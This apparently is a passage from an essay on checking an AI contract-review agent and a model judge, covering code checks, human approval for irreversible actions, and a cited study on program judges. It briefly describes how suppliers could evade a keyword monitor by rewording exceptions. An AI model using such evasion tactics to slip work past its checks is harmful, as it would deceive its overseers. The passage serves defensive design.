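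| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Can be undone** | Accept automatically after the check | Accept, then review a sample or check later |
| **Can't be undone** | Run a strict check before the effect | Get human approval, or don't use a model at this step |

The contract agent can rewrite a draft in a private folder repeatedly, but it can't take back an email, so the exit check has to come before sending. It is hard to check whether a newly worded clause caps liability. The company could make this check easy by having the model choose from standard clauses written by lawyers, with blanks for names and amounts. Ordinary code could then confirm that the text around the blanks is unchanged and that the amounts are within limits.

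The envelope helps less with the checker's original task. Two wordings of a draft may be equivalent, but "yes" and "no" on clause 17 lead to different decisions about the contract, so the company has to reduce that variation by one of the other methods.

### Dividing up the 40 clauses

The company can now separate the questions that code can settle from those that need someone to interpret the text.

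| Question | How to settle it |
|---|---|
| Does every clause have a readable verdict? | Code |
| Does the clause match one that a lawyer has approved, with the same definitions? | Code |
| Does clause 31 cite clause 17 by number? | Code |
| Does the judge's quotation appear in the clause? | Code |
| Is a stated cap within the company's limit? | Code, after someone identifies the right amount |
| Does the clause contain "except" or "other than"? | Code finds the words, and a lawyer decides what they do |
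| Which limits does "the foregoing limits" refer to? | Judge or lawyer |
| Does an exception lift the cap for some kind of breach? | Judge or lawyer |

Suppose 25 of the 40 clauses match approved ones word for word, so the judge has to read only 15. If it is right on 98% of them and its errors are independent, it has a 74% chance of getting all 15 right, compared with 45% for all 40. When the supplier returns a draft with one changed clause and the same definitions, the program reuses the stored verdicts for the other clauses and needs at most one new verdict from the judge.

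At the end, the program refuses to approve a contract if any verdict is missing, any quotation is invented or the word search has found an exception that no lawyer has reviewed. Forty verdicts of "no" from the judge can't override that refusal. The approval stays provisional until all these checks have passed, and the program emails the supplier only after that.

One objection is that such rules check only what someone has formalised, while the most serious mistakes are about meaning. Code can confirm that a quotation appears in clause 17, but not that the model judge interpreted it correctly. Adding rules may even make the remaining errors harder to notice, if staff trust a contract more because it has passed many checks.

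Rules can still be useful without understanding the clause, although the objection is right about what they can verify. A rule that can only send clauses to a lawyer never causes a false accept, however incomplete it is. At worst, it wastes the lawyer's time. The company should therefore let code clear a clause only when its text and definitions exactly match approved ones, and use weaker signs, such as the word "except", only to request a review.

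Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, provide some evidence for a similar division of work. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs that compare chatbot answers, then selected committees of fewer than 20 programs. The committees averaged 78.1% accuracy across five datasets, compared with 85.7% for the strongest language-model judge they tested. But when the committee decided the clear cases and passed uncertain ones to a small model, OLMo-2-7B, the combination was five percentage points more accurate than that model alone and 2.9 times as fast. A strong judge has less to gain. Their system also lets programs make final decisions in both directions, which would be too risky for the contract checker because cases on which the programs are confidently wrong never reach the model.

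Suppliers can also exploit fixed rules. Agichtein and colleagues warn, without having tested it, that people who can read a grading program could tailor their work to it. A supplier who learned that "except" triggers a review could write the exception as a separate sentence. The company should keep its word list private and have a lawyer read a random sample of the contracts that passed.

A person therefore decides clause 17, with help from the model and the code. Suzuki's system for medical documents works this way. The model proposes a label, a reason and quotations, code checks the quotations against the source, and an expert makes the judgement that enters the record. The quotation check alone wouldn't be enough for clause 17, because the model could accurately quote "liability is limited to one year's fees" and stop before the exception. The program should therefore show the lawyer the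 whole clause with the model's quotation highlighted, so that she can see what the model left out.
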